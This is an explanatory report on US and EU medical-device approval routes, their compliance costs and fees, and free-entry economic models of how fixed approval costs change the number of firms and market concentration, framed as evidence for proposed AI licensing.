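# What medical device markets show about compliance costs and industry concentration

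## How are medical devices approved, and what is market concentration?

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would require a developer to obtain a licence before it releases a powerful model. An expensive review could affect how many developers remain, and which ones. Medical devices are a useful place to look for evidence because governments have required makers to pass a review before sale for decades, and the cost of passing varies enormously within an industry that makes everything from crutches and contact lenses to pacemakers and CT scanners. In the United States, a firm that makes ventilator tubing can usually start selling once it has registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that oversees devices, whereas a firm with a new heart implant must normally run clinical trials first. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites a 2010 survey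 in which firms' FDA-related costs averaged $24 million on the middle route and $75 million on the most demanding one.

The devices that face the strictest review are also the riskiest and often the hardest to engineer, so few firms might make them even if review were free. Simply comparing the cheap and expensive approval routes would therefore mislead. But the FDA sometimes moves a whole device type to a lower or higher risk class, which is called reclassification. This changes the cost of approval while the product stays the same, so researchers can compare reclassified devices with similar ones whose class did not change.

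### The three classes

Congress extended the FDA's oversight to devices with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Under that law the FDA sorts products into generic device types and assigns each type to a class according to its risk. The types are narrow, so daily-wear and extended-wear soft contact lenses are separate types.

Class I holds the lowest-risk devices. Their makers generally have to register and follow the basic rules for all devices, such as those on labelling, but they need no review before sale. Class II holds moderate-risk devices, and most of those that are reviewed reach the market through a 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Class III holds the highest-risk devices, which generally need premarket approval (PMA). A device's class does not always determine its route to market. In 1997 Congress exempted most Class I and many Class II devices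 from premarket review, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) recounts. A markedly new kind of device starts out in Class III, even if it later proves harmless, because its risks are not yet known.

The FDA *approves* a PMA, *clears* a 510(k) and *grants* a De Novo request, which is the route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. In ordinary speech, all three are called "approval".

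### One device on three routes

The soft contact lens shows how the routes differ, because the FDA moved it from Class III to Class II in 1994.

While the lens was in Class III, a maker needed a PMA. It had to test the lens in the laboratory, run a clinical study on wearers, and submit the results as evidence that the lens was safe and effective. On today's timetable, the FDA first checks that the application is complete, then raises any serious deficiencies within 90 days and aims to decide within 180 "FDA days", or 320 if it consults an outside advisory committee. FDA days exclude the time an applicant spends answering a letter about major deficiencies, so the real wait is longer. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, applications from fiscal 2023 took 302 days on average from submission to decision, against a goal of 290. That average covers original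 PMAs and major supplements, which are requests to change an approved device.

A second firm with a nearly identical lens had to file its own PMA, because a device subject to PMA review cannot serve as the comparison in a 510(k). Manufacturers' data were proprietary, and Rogers gives the FDA's reliance on such data as the main reason the lens reclassification took nearly a decade.

Once the lens was in Class II, a new maker could file a 510(k). The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, which may well be a competitor's lens. It must then show that its own lens is substantially equivalent, meaning that the lens has the same intended use and that any differences in technology raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. A lens made of a new plastic, for instance, would need test results on that plastic. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratory, though the FDA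 can ask for clinical data. The agency aims to raise problems within 60 FDA days and to decide within 90. Once cleared, the lens can serve as a predicate for later ones.

The maker has to match an existing lens, and nobody re-examines whether that lens was good enough. The maker can also match more than one product. More than half of the submissions that the Institute of Medicine considered cited several predicates, and some matched the intended use of one device and the technology of another.

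Few 510(k) applications that reach a decision fail. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), named after the law under which device makers pay fees for review, gives results for fiscal 2025 as of the end of June 2026. Reviewers had found 3,234 devices substantially equivalent and 143 not, a pass rate of about 96%. Another 386 applications were withdrawn or deleted, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 86%. The average time from submission to decision was 141 days, and the FDA held the file for about 76 of them.

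Suppose a maker builds a sensor into the lens to record pressure inside the eye. No lens on sale does that, so the maker has no predicate, and by default the product falls into Class III. Since 1997, the maker has been able to file a De Novo request instead of a PMA. The request asks the FDA to place the device in Class I or II because the general rules for devices, plus special requirements for this type if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 150 FDA days, but it has committed to meeting that goal for only 70% of requests, compared with 95% for a 510(k). If the FDA agrees, the sensor lens becomes the first of a new device type, and the next firm to make one can file a 510(k) with it as the predicate, so the first maker's spending on the De Novo request also benefits its competitors.

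### How many devices take each route

The FDA receives far more 510(k)s than De Novo requests or original PMAs. In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), it received 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Its device centre received 51 original PMAs that year, about one for every 81 510(k)s, after 42 in fiscal 2024 and 44 in fiscal 2023.

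Some published PMA figures are larger because they include supplements. The FDA's report to Congress gives 90 for fiscal 2025, which includes the most substantial supplements, and the figure of 581 in the agency's fee proposals also includes two other kinds. Supplements matter to the question of who is in the market because only a firm that already holds an approval can file one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities*, searched the agency's databases for devices authorised in calendar 2025 and found 41 PMAs and 2,210 PMA supplements, so most authorisations on the most demanding route were for changes to devices that were already approved.

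Small firms are common on the other two routes. In fiscal 2025, 51% of 510(k) submitters and 81% of those filing De Novo requests qualified as small businesses. These shares leave out firms that looked at the requirements and gave up, and those firms matter most for judging how costly approval affects a market.

The number of submissions also does not track the number of competitors in any simple way. The FDA received fewer than 1,000 510(k)s in 1976, about 7,000 in 1989 and about 4,000 in 2009. Part of the 1989 peak came from a rule change that ended an exemption for examination gloves. The Institute of Medicine could not tell from the later decline whether innovation had changed.

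### Certification in Europe

To sell a medical device in the European Union, which has no counterpart to the FDA for devices, a manufacturer needs a CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements, and it allows sale in every member state. Manufacturers can generally make this declaration themselves for the lowest-risk devices. For other devices, they hire a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to certify devices. Under the older rules, a notified body would have audited a soft contact lens manufacturer's quality system and examined its technical documents.

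The two systems also asked for different proof. Grennan and Town (2018), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared them for Class III devices, using coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA required evidence that a device was safe and effective, while notified bodies certified that it was safe and performed as its maker intended. The two standards are nearly the same for a contact lens, because a lens that corrects vision as intended also benefits the patient. But a stent may open the artery as designed and still leave patients no better off than an older stent would, and finding that out often takes a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town liken the EU requirements for such devices to the first two phases of drug testing, and the additional US requirements to the large third phase.

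Makers therefore tended to launch in Europe well before the United States, if they entered the US market at all. Grennan and Town attribute the difference in rules to political history rather than to differences in demand for the devices. If they are right, researchers have another way to study the effects of costlier approval, by comparing the same product under both sets of rules at the same time. The contrast applies mainly to the period before May 2021, when the EU began to apply its 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which tightened certification.

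### Fixed costs, entry and concentration

A *fixed cost* is a cost that does not depend on how many units a firm sells. One example is the standard fee for a PMA application, which the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists as $636,732 for fiscal 2027. A clinical trial is also a fixed cost, and usually a much larger one. The plastic in each lens is not a fixed cost, because a firm that sells more lenses buys more plastic.

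A *compliance cost* is what a firm spends because a rule requires it, beyond what it would have spent anyway. For example, a careful lens maker would test for eye irritation even if no rule required it, so only the additional testing that the FDA demands counts as a compliance cost. Some compliance costs are fixed, like an application fee, while others grow with sales, like the cost of printing a required leaflet for every box.

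*Entry* happens when a firm starts to sell in a market where it did not sell before. Studies of devices distinguish *new entry* into a device type, by a firm new to the FDA, from *incumbent entry*, by a firm that already has other devices. A rule could shift the mix towards experienced firms without changing the total number of entrants.

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

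HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight. Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, and whenever a firm leaves or enters, the others gain or lose sales in proportion to their size.

| Market | Shares (%) | HHI |
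|---|---|---|
| Four firms | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The smallest firm leaves | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | about 3,580 |
| Five small firms join the original four | 38, 28.5, 19, 9.5, and five with 1 each | about 2,710 |

In the last row, the number of firms has more than doubled, but the index has fallen by only about a tenth. A rule that keeps out many small entrants can therefore leave measured concentration almost unchanged, at least until one of those entrants would have grown large. So a finding about the number of firms does not settle what happened to concentration, or vice versa.

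Both also depend on where one draws the boundary of the market. The US industry as a whole looks crowded, with 25,530 registered manufacturing firms and 264,670 devices in the *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from the FDA's device centre. But a cardiologist who needs a stent cannot use a contact lens instead. Grennan and Town found that US physicians had an average of 11 coronary stents to choose from between 2004 and 2013, so on average at most 11 makers were competing, and fewer if any of them sold more than one model. For most purposes, a device type is much closer to a real market than the whole industry is. A fixed approval cost also affects competition at that level, because a firm pays it for each product.

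FDA records show which firms submitted which devices, so a researcher can count entrants for each device type over decades, as Rogers does. Computing an HHI also requires sales figures, which are mostly private. To study stents alone, Grennan and Town relied on monthly prices and quantities from a market research company. There is therefore much more evidence on how approval costs affect entry than on how they affect concentration.

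## How does a fixed approval cost change the number of firms?

A standard two-stage economic model links the fixed cost of entering a market to the number of firms in it, and so to the HHI. In the first stage, many identical firms each decide whether to pay a fixed cost F, which for a device covers development and approval. In the second, the firms that paid make the product and compete. Each firm enters only if it expects its second-stage earnings to cover F.

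### The free-entry model

Suppose demand follows a straight line, p = a − bQ, where p is the price, Q is the total number of units the firms sell, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how far the price must fall to sell one more unit. Every unit costs c to make. Each firm chooses its own output and takes the others' output as given, a form of competition that Augustin Cournot analysed in 1838. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) solves this case and several others.

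If a firm sells q units and its rivals sell R units between them, it earns (a − b(q + R) − c) × q before fixed costs. That amount is largest when

a − c − 2bq − bR = 0

Identical firms make the same choice, so with N firms R equals (N − 1)q, and the equation gives q = (a − c) / (b(N + 1)). The margin on each unit, p − c, then comes to (a − c) / (N + 1). Multiplying output by margin gives what each firm earns before fixed costs:

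earnings per firm = M / (N + 1)², where M = (a − c)² / b

M measures the size of the market. It grows when there are more buyers or when buyers value the device more, and a monopolist would earn M/4. Firms keep entering until one more would push earnings below F, so apart from rounding down to a whole number of firms,

N + 1 = √(M / F)

Take an invented device for which M is $2,400 million over the product's life.

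| Firms | Earnings per firm before fixed costs ($ million) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150.0 | 3,333 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 49.0 | 1,667 |
| 7 | 37.5 | 1,429 |
| 8 | 29.6 | 1,250 |

In the 2010 survey that produced the FDA-related figures of $24 million and $75 million, the average total cost was $31 million for a 510(k) device and $94 million for a PMA device. If F is $31 million, seven firms can cover it and an eighth could not. If F is $94 million, only four can. The HHI rises from 1,429 with seven firms to 2,500 with four.

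Tripling the fixed cost removes fewer than half of the firms, because each departure leaves the remaining firms with a larger share of the market and a higher margin. With four firms instead of seven, buyers pay a margin that is 60% higher, and total sales are about 9% lower. To keep seven firms at the higher cost, M would have to reach 64 × $94 million, or about $6,000 million, 2.5 times its original size.

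A higher approval cost can leave a small market without the product. A monopolist covers its costs only if M is at least 4F, or $124 million at the lower cost and $376 million at the higher one. A device whose market size falls between those figures would be made only under the cheaper approval route.

The square root comes partly from the model's assumptions. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the same relation for a Cournot market with a differently shaped demand curve, but Polo's other models have different exponents. In one, buyers' tastes lie around a circle, each product competes mainly with its neighbours, and the number of firms varies with the cube root of market size divided by fixed cost. In another, the logit model, each product has its own appeal to some buyers, and the number of firms minus one varies in direct proportion to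 that ratio. If seven firms are just breaking even and the fixed cost triples, about 4.9 firms remain in the circle model, 3.6 in the Cournot model and 3 in the logit model, ignoring the need for whole numbers. The number of firms falls in all three models, but the square root is not a precise forecast for stents or contact lenses.

### Compliance relative to other fixed costs

Only part of F comes from regulation. Let D be the fixed cost of developing the device with no approval rule, and C the fixed compliance cost, so that F = D + C. Then

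N + 1 = √(M / D) ÷ √(1 + C/D)

Without the rule, N + 1 would be √(M / D), so the rule divides it by √(1 + C/D). The effect depends on how large compliance is compared with the other fixed costs, and the dollar amount on its own says little. With M still at $2,400 million and D at $20 million:

| C/D | Compliance cost ($ million) | Total fixed cost ($ million) | Firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
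| 0 | 0 | 20 | 9 | 1,111 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 22 | 9 | 1,111 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 25 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 6 | 1,667 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 4 | 2,500 |

The $2 million rule drives out no firms, because each of the nine earns $24 million and can absorb it. The $20 million rule drives out a third of them. If the product cost $1 billion to develop, the same $20 million would lower N + 1 by only 1%. The same would be true for a company spending $1 billion to train an AI model.

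C is hard to measure. If all the FDA-related spending in the 2010 survey counted as compliance, a 510(k) device would have a C of $24 million and a D of $7 million, and the rule would cut N + 1 by half. But any trials the maker would have run anyway belong in D, which makes the effect smaller.

### Delay, risk and experience

Approval takes time as well as money. If a newer product will displace the device by a certain date, each month of waiting is a month of lost sales, which shrinks M. Suppose M accrues evenly over ten years and approval takes two of them. M falls to $1,920 million, and at a fixed cost of $94 million the market has room for three firms instead of four. The firm must also pay its staff while it waits. Grennan and Town cite an industry estimate of $1.6 million for each month of delay.

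In the model Rogers uses, delay deters small and inexperienced firms the most because they need outside money to survive the wait. Risk also deters entry, because a firm cannot recover its spending on a trial if the device fails or sells less than expected. Pindyck calculates in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* that, under reasonable assumptions, the risk-adjusted sunk cost of entry is far larger than the direct cost.

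Approval also costs some firms more than others. Suppose that three experienced firms can get the invented device approved for a total of $50 million each, while a newcomer needs $94 million. There is room for four firms, so one newcomer enters. If the FDA then eases its requirements, and the costs fall to $20 million for experienced firms and $31 million for newcomers, there is room for seven firms. If no other experienced firm is interested, the number of newcomers rises from one to four. As long as some newcomers are active, their costs determine how many firms the market holds, and therefore the price. Polo sets out a general version of this result, in which total output depends only on the costs of the marginal entrants. A reform that made review cheaper only for firms that had been through it before would therefore raise their profits and leave buyers no better off.

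A firm that has already paid for approval cannot get the money back by leaving, so it stays as long as the price exceeds its unit cost. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found that the number of producers rose with the ratio of sunk to variable costs after controlling for market size and the cost of entry, which suggests that sunk costs kept firms from leaving. So if a government raises the requirements for new devices only, the existing makers remain and the rule deters new ones. Suppose the seven firms in the example paid $31 million each and a new rule makes the eighth pay $94 million. The market would have to more than triple before an eighth firm entered, whereas growth of about 5% would have been enough before the rule.

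### Costs that firms raise themselves

So far, each firm has paid a fixed cost F that does not depend on its rivals' choices. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton distinguished such costs from those that firms choose to incur to compete with each other, chiefly advertising and research. A better or better-known product wins more sales in a larger market, so firms spend more on improving and promoting their products. That spending can absorb the extra revenue that would otherwise have supported new entrants.

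Polo illustrates this with a simple model in which the price is fixed and firms compete through advertising. A firm's market share is its own spending raised to a power γ, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all firms, so a higher γ means that buyers respond more strongly to advertising. If γ is above 1, the number of firms never exceeds γ/(γ − 1), however large the market becomes. With γ at 1.25, the limit is five firms. If sales bring in a total of $2,400 million above unit costs, five firms would spend all of it on advertising, even with no approval cost. A fixed approval cost of $31 million leaves four firms, and one of $94 million leaves three. The approval cost still reduces the number of firms, but the increase from $31 million to $94 million removes one firm out of four, compared with three out of seven in the Cournot model.

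Evidence from outside medicine supports Sutton's distinction. Symeonidis found that in UK manufacturing, larger markets were less concentrated where sunk costs came mainly from technology, but that this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. Ventilator tubing probably resembles the first group, and coronary stents, whose makers compete on trial results and new designs, probably resemble the second. Removing the approval cost for stents might therefore add fewer firms than the basic model implies. Concentration would not necessarily harm patients in such a market. In Ford and Stern's simulation of Sutton's model, quality rose faster than price as the market grew, even though the number of firms fell.

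### Rules that raise rivals' costs

Firms may welcome a costly rule if it hurts their competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs requires no such loss and is profitable even if the rivals stay, because they produce less and the price rises. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

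*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can gain from a higher fixed cost even when it falls on every firm equally, so long as the firm expects to be one of the survivors. In the invented market, when F is $31 million, seven firms each make $6.5 million after fixed costs. If F rises to $67 million, only four firms can stay, and each makes $29 million. At $94 million there are still four firms, but each makes just $2 million and would have preferred the original rule. Incumbents therefore have reason to support some increases and oppose others, so we cannot tell from their lobbying alone whether a rule is anticompetitive. Hviid and Olczak cite earlier work on a case close to devices, in which US makers of brand-name drugs in the 1970s lobbied for regulation that disadvantaged generic producers.

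### Approval as a source of demand

All of these arguments assume that approval leaves M unchanged or shrinks it, but approval may also enlarge it. If buyers cannot tell good devices from bad, they will pay only for average quality, and makers of good devices may leave. Leland showed in 1979 that this decline in quality is general in such markets and that a minimum standard can raise welfare in some cases. He added that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high. Later, Metzger confirmed that the quality problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, and *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* argued that even certification, which informs buyers without banning anyone, reduces competition and so does consumers some harm.

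Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, explain how an approval agency could increase sales even if it did little to improve quality. In their model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows how good the product is, but the firm has a better estimate. The firm can pay for up to two tests before it applies or gives up. The regulator demands slightly higher expected quality than the firm can show at the outset. Suppose it requires an expected success rate of 41%, while the firm's estimate is 40% for a stronger product and 30% for a weaker one, each based on the equivalent of ten trials. The stronger product needs one successful test to meet the requirement, which raises its estimate to 5 in 11, or 45%. The weaker product needs two, which raise its estimate to 5 in 12, or just under 42%. Firms therefore run tests they would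 otherwise have skipped, and buyers learn from the results. In the model, buyers then use more of the product and switch more readily to better ones.

They model a single firm and leave out some of the costs of regulation, so their result does not establish that approval increases the number of firms. Under the free-entry formula, if approval raises F from $31 million to $94 million, keeping seven firms in the market requires enough extra demand to make M 2.5 times as large. Because M depends on the square of a − c, the most any buyer would pay above the unit cost has to rise by about 58%.

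Grennan and Town's stent data show that some of this effect is real. Use of a stent in European hospitals rose and became less erratic while its maker was running trials for US approval, but stents outside such trials showed neither trend. Grennan and Town also estimate that the stent market would shrink significantly if Europe required no testing at all. However, stents are high-risk implants, and a hospital buying ventilator tubing has much less to learn from a trial.

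### Too many firms

Even where approval reduces the number of firms, society may not be worse off. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, pointed out that an entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms. The entrant gains from those sales, but society gains little because the buyers would have been supplied anyway. When products are identical, free entry therefore tends to bring in too many firms, each paying its own fixed cost. In the Cournot model, the number of firms that maximises the combined benefit to buyers and sellers satisfies (N + 1)³ = M/F, whereas the number under free entry satisfies (N + 1)² = M/F. Seven firms therefore enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best.

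The invented market happens to match the first of these cases. With F at $31 million, the combined benefit is about $964 million with seven firms and $1,032 million with three. Mankiw and Whinston suggest a tax on entry, such as a licence fee. A fee of $66 million would leave three firms, and the combined benefit would still be $1,032 million because the government receives the fee.

A testing requirement works differently, because trials use up staff, materials and time. If each firm must spend an extra $63 million on tests, four firms remain and the combined benefit falls to $776 million. The information from the tests, plus any harm prevented, would have to be worth about $188 million for society to be as well off as it was with seven firms. So the excess-entry argument weakens the case against having fewer firms, but it does not by itself justify spending on approval.

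The argument also assumes that one firm's device is as good as another's. When products differ, an entrant adds variety but cannot charge buyers the full value of the wider choice. Mankiw and Whinston show that free entry can then bring in too few firms. Variety seems to matter for stents. Grennan and Town estimate that the benefit to European consumers grew 10% between 2004 and 2013, and attribute the growth to a wider range of products because the average quality of new stents did not improve. A device that only one firm could make may also stay off the market even though its benefits exceed its costs. If M is $300 million and F is $94 million, a monopolist would earn $75 million before paying F and so would stay out, although buyers and the firm together would have gained about $18 million from the device.

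### Predictions for device markets

When the FDA moves a device type to a lower class, F falls. If cost is the main obstacle, more firms should submit devices of that type. If buyers relied on the stricter review, M should fall as well, and entry should rise only a little or even decline. Submission counts can show which effect is larger but cannot measure each one separately.

The change in the number of firms should depend on the approval cost relative to the development cost (C/D), so easing even a cheap requirement could bring in many firms if the device is also cheap to develop. Newcomers should respond more than experienced firms. Prices should fall where more firms enter. Device types with small markets should gain their only makers when the approval cost falls and lose them when it rises.

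The model gives the number of firms in a market, while FDA records show how many enter each year, so the two can change by different proportions. If a market grows from four firms to seven within a few years, after a decade with hardly any entry, annual entry can rise severalfold while the number of firms less than doubles.

The effect of stricter rules should depend on whether they cover existing devices. If they apply only to new devices, existing makers should stay, but few new firms should enter. If existing devices must be certified again, each maker has to decide whether a device's remaining sales justify the new cost, and makers should quickly withdraw some devices, starting with those that sell least.

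## What does approval cost a device maker?

The costs in the free-entry examples, $31 million for a 510(k) device and $94 million for a PMA device, come from a survey of 204 US companies. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, asked executives how many months each stage from concept to FDA decision had taken and how much the company had spent per month. They multiplied the two to get a cost for each stage. The stages they linked to the FDA, including clinical trials, accounted for $24 million of the 510(k) total and $75 million of the PMA total. Both totals exclude the costs of marketing the device and getting insurers to pay for it.

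Costs were calculated by the month, so slow stages were expensive. Before it can test a risky device on patients, a company needs an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to run the trial. Each month spent seeking one cost the maker of a PMA device more than $750,000. Companies said getting the exemption took nearly 14 months on average, whereas the FDA reported an average review of 27 days. The FDA timed single applications, only 56% of which it approved in the first round, while companies counted all the time until they had permission. Companies also reported 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval of a PMA, while the agency reported nine months from filing. The 54 months include the trials, as well as some reviews that were still unfinished when the company answered.

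Several features of the survey probably push its averages up. Trade associations and investors supported the work, including the venture capital firm and the device company that employed Makower. Two industry associations distributed the questionnaire. About 31% of one association's members took part, as did 17% of the roughly 750 companies the other could have reached. Companies with a grievance had more reason to answer, although some told Makower and colleagues that they would not take part for fear of retaliation by the FDA. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but did not assess the method.

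Most respondents were also small, venture-backed companies with a single family of products, and the median had 33 employees. Such a company spends nearly its whole payroll on one device, so a month of waiting costs it about as much as a month of running the business. Their devices were unusual too. About 55% of respondents had taken the ordinary 510(k) route and 32% the PMA route, yet in 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 510(k)s and approved only 15 original PMAs. Makower and colleagues inferred from the size of the costs that most respondents had new devices that needed clinical data, rather than simple extensions of existing product lines.

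### An ordinary 510(k)

If every 510(k) cost $31 million, the 4,151 that the FDA received in fiscal 2025 would have cost their makers about $129 billion. That is about three quarters of the $173 billion that Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, estimate was spent on devices and diagnostic tests in the US in 2016. Makers cannot plausibly be spending that much on new 510(k)s alone.

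The size of the applicants supports the same conclusion. The 51% of submitters who qualified as small businesses had annual sales of $100 million or less, including their affiliates' sales. Even for a company at that limit, $31 million is almost a third of a year's sales. A start-up can raise that much from investors before it sells anything, as many of the surveyed companies did, but a small contact lens maker that depends on its sales could not do so for each new lens.

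The FDA made a much lower estimate when it moved a type of tuberculosis test from Class III to Class II in about 2014. Its *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Systems for Mycobacterium tuberculosis complex* starts from a 1986 article that implied a cost of $21 a page for preparing a 510(k). It raises this to $41 for inflation and multiplies it by 3,000 pages, which gives about $123,000. It estimates the cost of preparing a PMA at about $1.06 million. These figures cover only the application, not the development or trials behind it, and pricing by the page is crude. The cost for a device that needs laboratory tests but no clinical trial should fall between $123,000 and $31 million, probably much nearer the lower figure.

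### Failed projects and the cost of capital

Makower and colleagues left out spending on devices that companies abandon and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues, who worked at a consultancy and at the FDA's parent department, included both. They modelled Class III devices that treat patients, such as pacemakers, but not diagnostic tests. They estimated that a maker spends $54 million in cash, in 2018 dollars, on one device up to approval. The figure rises to $522 million once failures and the cost of capital are counted.

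Their calculation for the feasibility study, a small early trial, shows how the cost grows. The average study enrols 42 patients at about $34,000 each, so the cash cost is $1.4 million. Of the devices that enter this stage, 48.0% go on to a pivotal study, the large trial meant to show that the device is safe and effective. Of those, 75.7% reach a PMA application, and the FDA approves 80.5% of the applications. The chance of getting from a feasibility study to approval is therefore

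0.480 × 0.757 × 0.805 ≈ 29.2%

A feasibility study costs about $1.4 million, and about 29.2% of these studies lead to an approved device, so makers pay for about 3.4 studies per approval, or about $4.9 million. They spend this money between 97 and 69 months before approval, or 6.9 years on average. Investors could have earned about 10.4% a year above inflation at similar risk, so each dollar spent has to be worth e^(0.104 × 6.9), or about $2.05, by approval. Including this return, the feasibility stage costs about $10.0 million per approved device.

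| Stage | Cash cost ($ million) | Chance of approval from this stage | With failures ($ million) | With failures and capital ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical (concept, prototype, laboratory and animal tests) | 20.0 | 14% | 145.7 | 442.8 |
| Feasibility study | 1.4 | 29% | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Pivotal study | 30.7 | 61% | 50.4 | 66.7 |
| FDA review | 1.9 | 81% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 54.0 | | 203.3 | 522.1 |

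The nonclinical stage makes up 85% of the final figure because most projects fail there and the money is tied up for more than ten years on average. It is also the least certain part, because Sertkaya and colleagues found no reliable public data on it and took its cost, length and success rate from interviews with nine experts. Their 95% interval for the total runs from $205 million to $3.4 billion.

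FDA review accounts for about 0.5% of the total, but this counts only what the maker spends on the application. Review lasts 17.4 months in the model, and the money already spent earns nothing in that time. By the model's figures, an instant decision would cut the cost of the nonclinical and feasibility stages by about $63 million, or 12% of the total. Eastern Research Group's *Therapeutic Complex Medical Device Development*, the government-commissioned report behind the model, estimates that more efficient FDA review and better interactions with the agency could lower development costs by 22.4%. Simpler trial protocols with fewer amendments could save 33.4%. This saving can exceed the clinical stage's 15% share of the total because quicker or more successful trials also reduce the cost of failure and capital in the earlier stages.

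In 2018 dollars, the survey's figure for a PMA device is $119 million, more than twice the $54 million in cash that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated. Part of the gap comes from the review stage, which took about 20% of spending in the survey and 3% in the Sertkaya model. The surveyed companies counted the cost of staying in business during the FDA's review. Sertkaya and colleagues left this out, reasoning that a larger company with other products on sale may not bear it, so each estimate may be right for the kind of firm it describes.

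### The FDA's fees

The FDA charges the following fees for fiscal 2027.

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| PMA application | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Annual report on a Class III device | $22,286 | $5,572 |
| Annual registration of an establishment | $13,785 | $13,785 |

The standard PMA fee is about 0.7% of the survey's $94 million, and the 510(k) fee is about 0.1% of its $31 million, so for devices like those in the survey, nearly all the burden comes from producing evidence and waiting. Fees matter more when an application is cheap to prepare. The 510(k) fee equals nearly a quarter of the $123,000 the FDA estimated for preparing an application. That fee has risen more than fivefold since about 2014, when it was $5,170.

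According to the FDA's *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees*, a firm pays about a quarter of the standard fee for most applications if its sales, including those of its affiliates, are $100 million or less. A firm with sales of up to $30 million pays nothing for its first PMA. The annual registration fee has no reduced rate. The FDA waives it only for a firm that has sales of $1 million or less, has paid the fee before, and can prove hardship. The FDA currently knows of no sufficient proof of hardship except active bankruptcy. A start-up registering for the first time pays in full because it has not paid the fee before. Over five years, a small firm with one 510(k) would pay $7,163 for the application and about $69,000 for registration at the current rate.

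Congress has to renew the fee programme before it expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA has negotiated a proposal for fiscal 2028 to 2032 with two trade associations, one of which helped run the 2010 survey. Fees for every type of submission would fall in fiscal 2028, and so would registration fees for domestic firms. US small businesses could have the registration fee waived without proving hardship. Some early requests for advice, now free, would cost $2,000, credited towards the firm's later application.

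Under the proposed user fee renewal, foreign firms, which account for 54% of registered establishments, would pay more to register. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that they would also lose access to the small-business waivers, and that the whole package would raise about $580 million a year, roughly 1.5% above the baseline. The FDA plans to send the package to Congress in January 2027. After the November midterm elections, an FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

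The proposed review-time targets may be worth more to some makers than the lower fees. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the FDA proposed an average 510(k) decision time of 128 days in fiscal 2028, falling to 112 days by fiscal 2032. The surveyed companies spent about $520,000 per month of 510(k) review, so at that rate cutting 16 days would save about $270,000, more than nine times the current standard fee. The goal for PMAs would stay at 285 days throughout.

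### How much of the cost is compliance?

Neither study separated the cost of compliance from the cost of ordinary development. Makers would do some of the same testing without the rule, because buyers also want evidence. At a public meeting on the fee proposal, Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, said that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has great difficulty justifying payment for a device with no clinical trials.

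The model by Sertkaya and colleagues allows a rough estimate under different assumptions. Suppose that, without the FDA, a maker would still run a pivotal study of the same length with half as many patients, and that the devices the FDA now rejects would have failed commercially anyway. Approval then costs the maker about $33 million for the extra patients, $2.5 million for the application and $63 million for the wait. That is about $100 million in all, or a fifth of the total.

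Suppose instead that the maker started selling at the point where the pivotal study now begins. Money would be tied up for five fewer years, and no device would drop out during the pivotal study or the review. The cost per marketed device would fall to about $165 million, so the rule would account for the other $357 million. The maker would also sell some devices that a pivotal study would have shown to be unsafe or useless.

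The choice of assumption changes what the Cournot free-entry formula predicts about the number of firms, N.

| Without the rule, the maker would | Cost due to the rule | Fall in N + 1 caused by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Run a half-size pivotal study and sell without review | about $100 million of $522 million | about 10% |
| Sell after the feasibility study | about $357 million of $522 million | about 44% |
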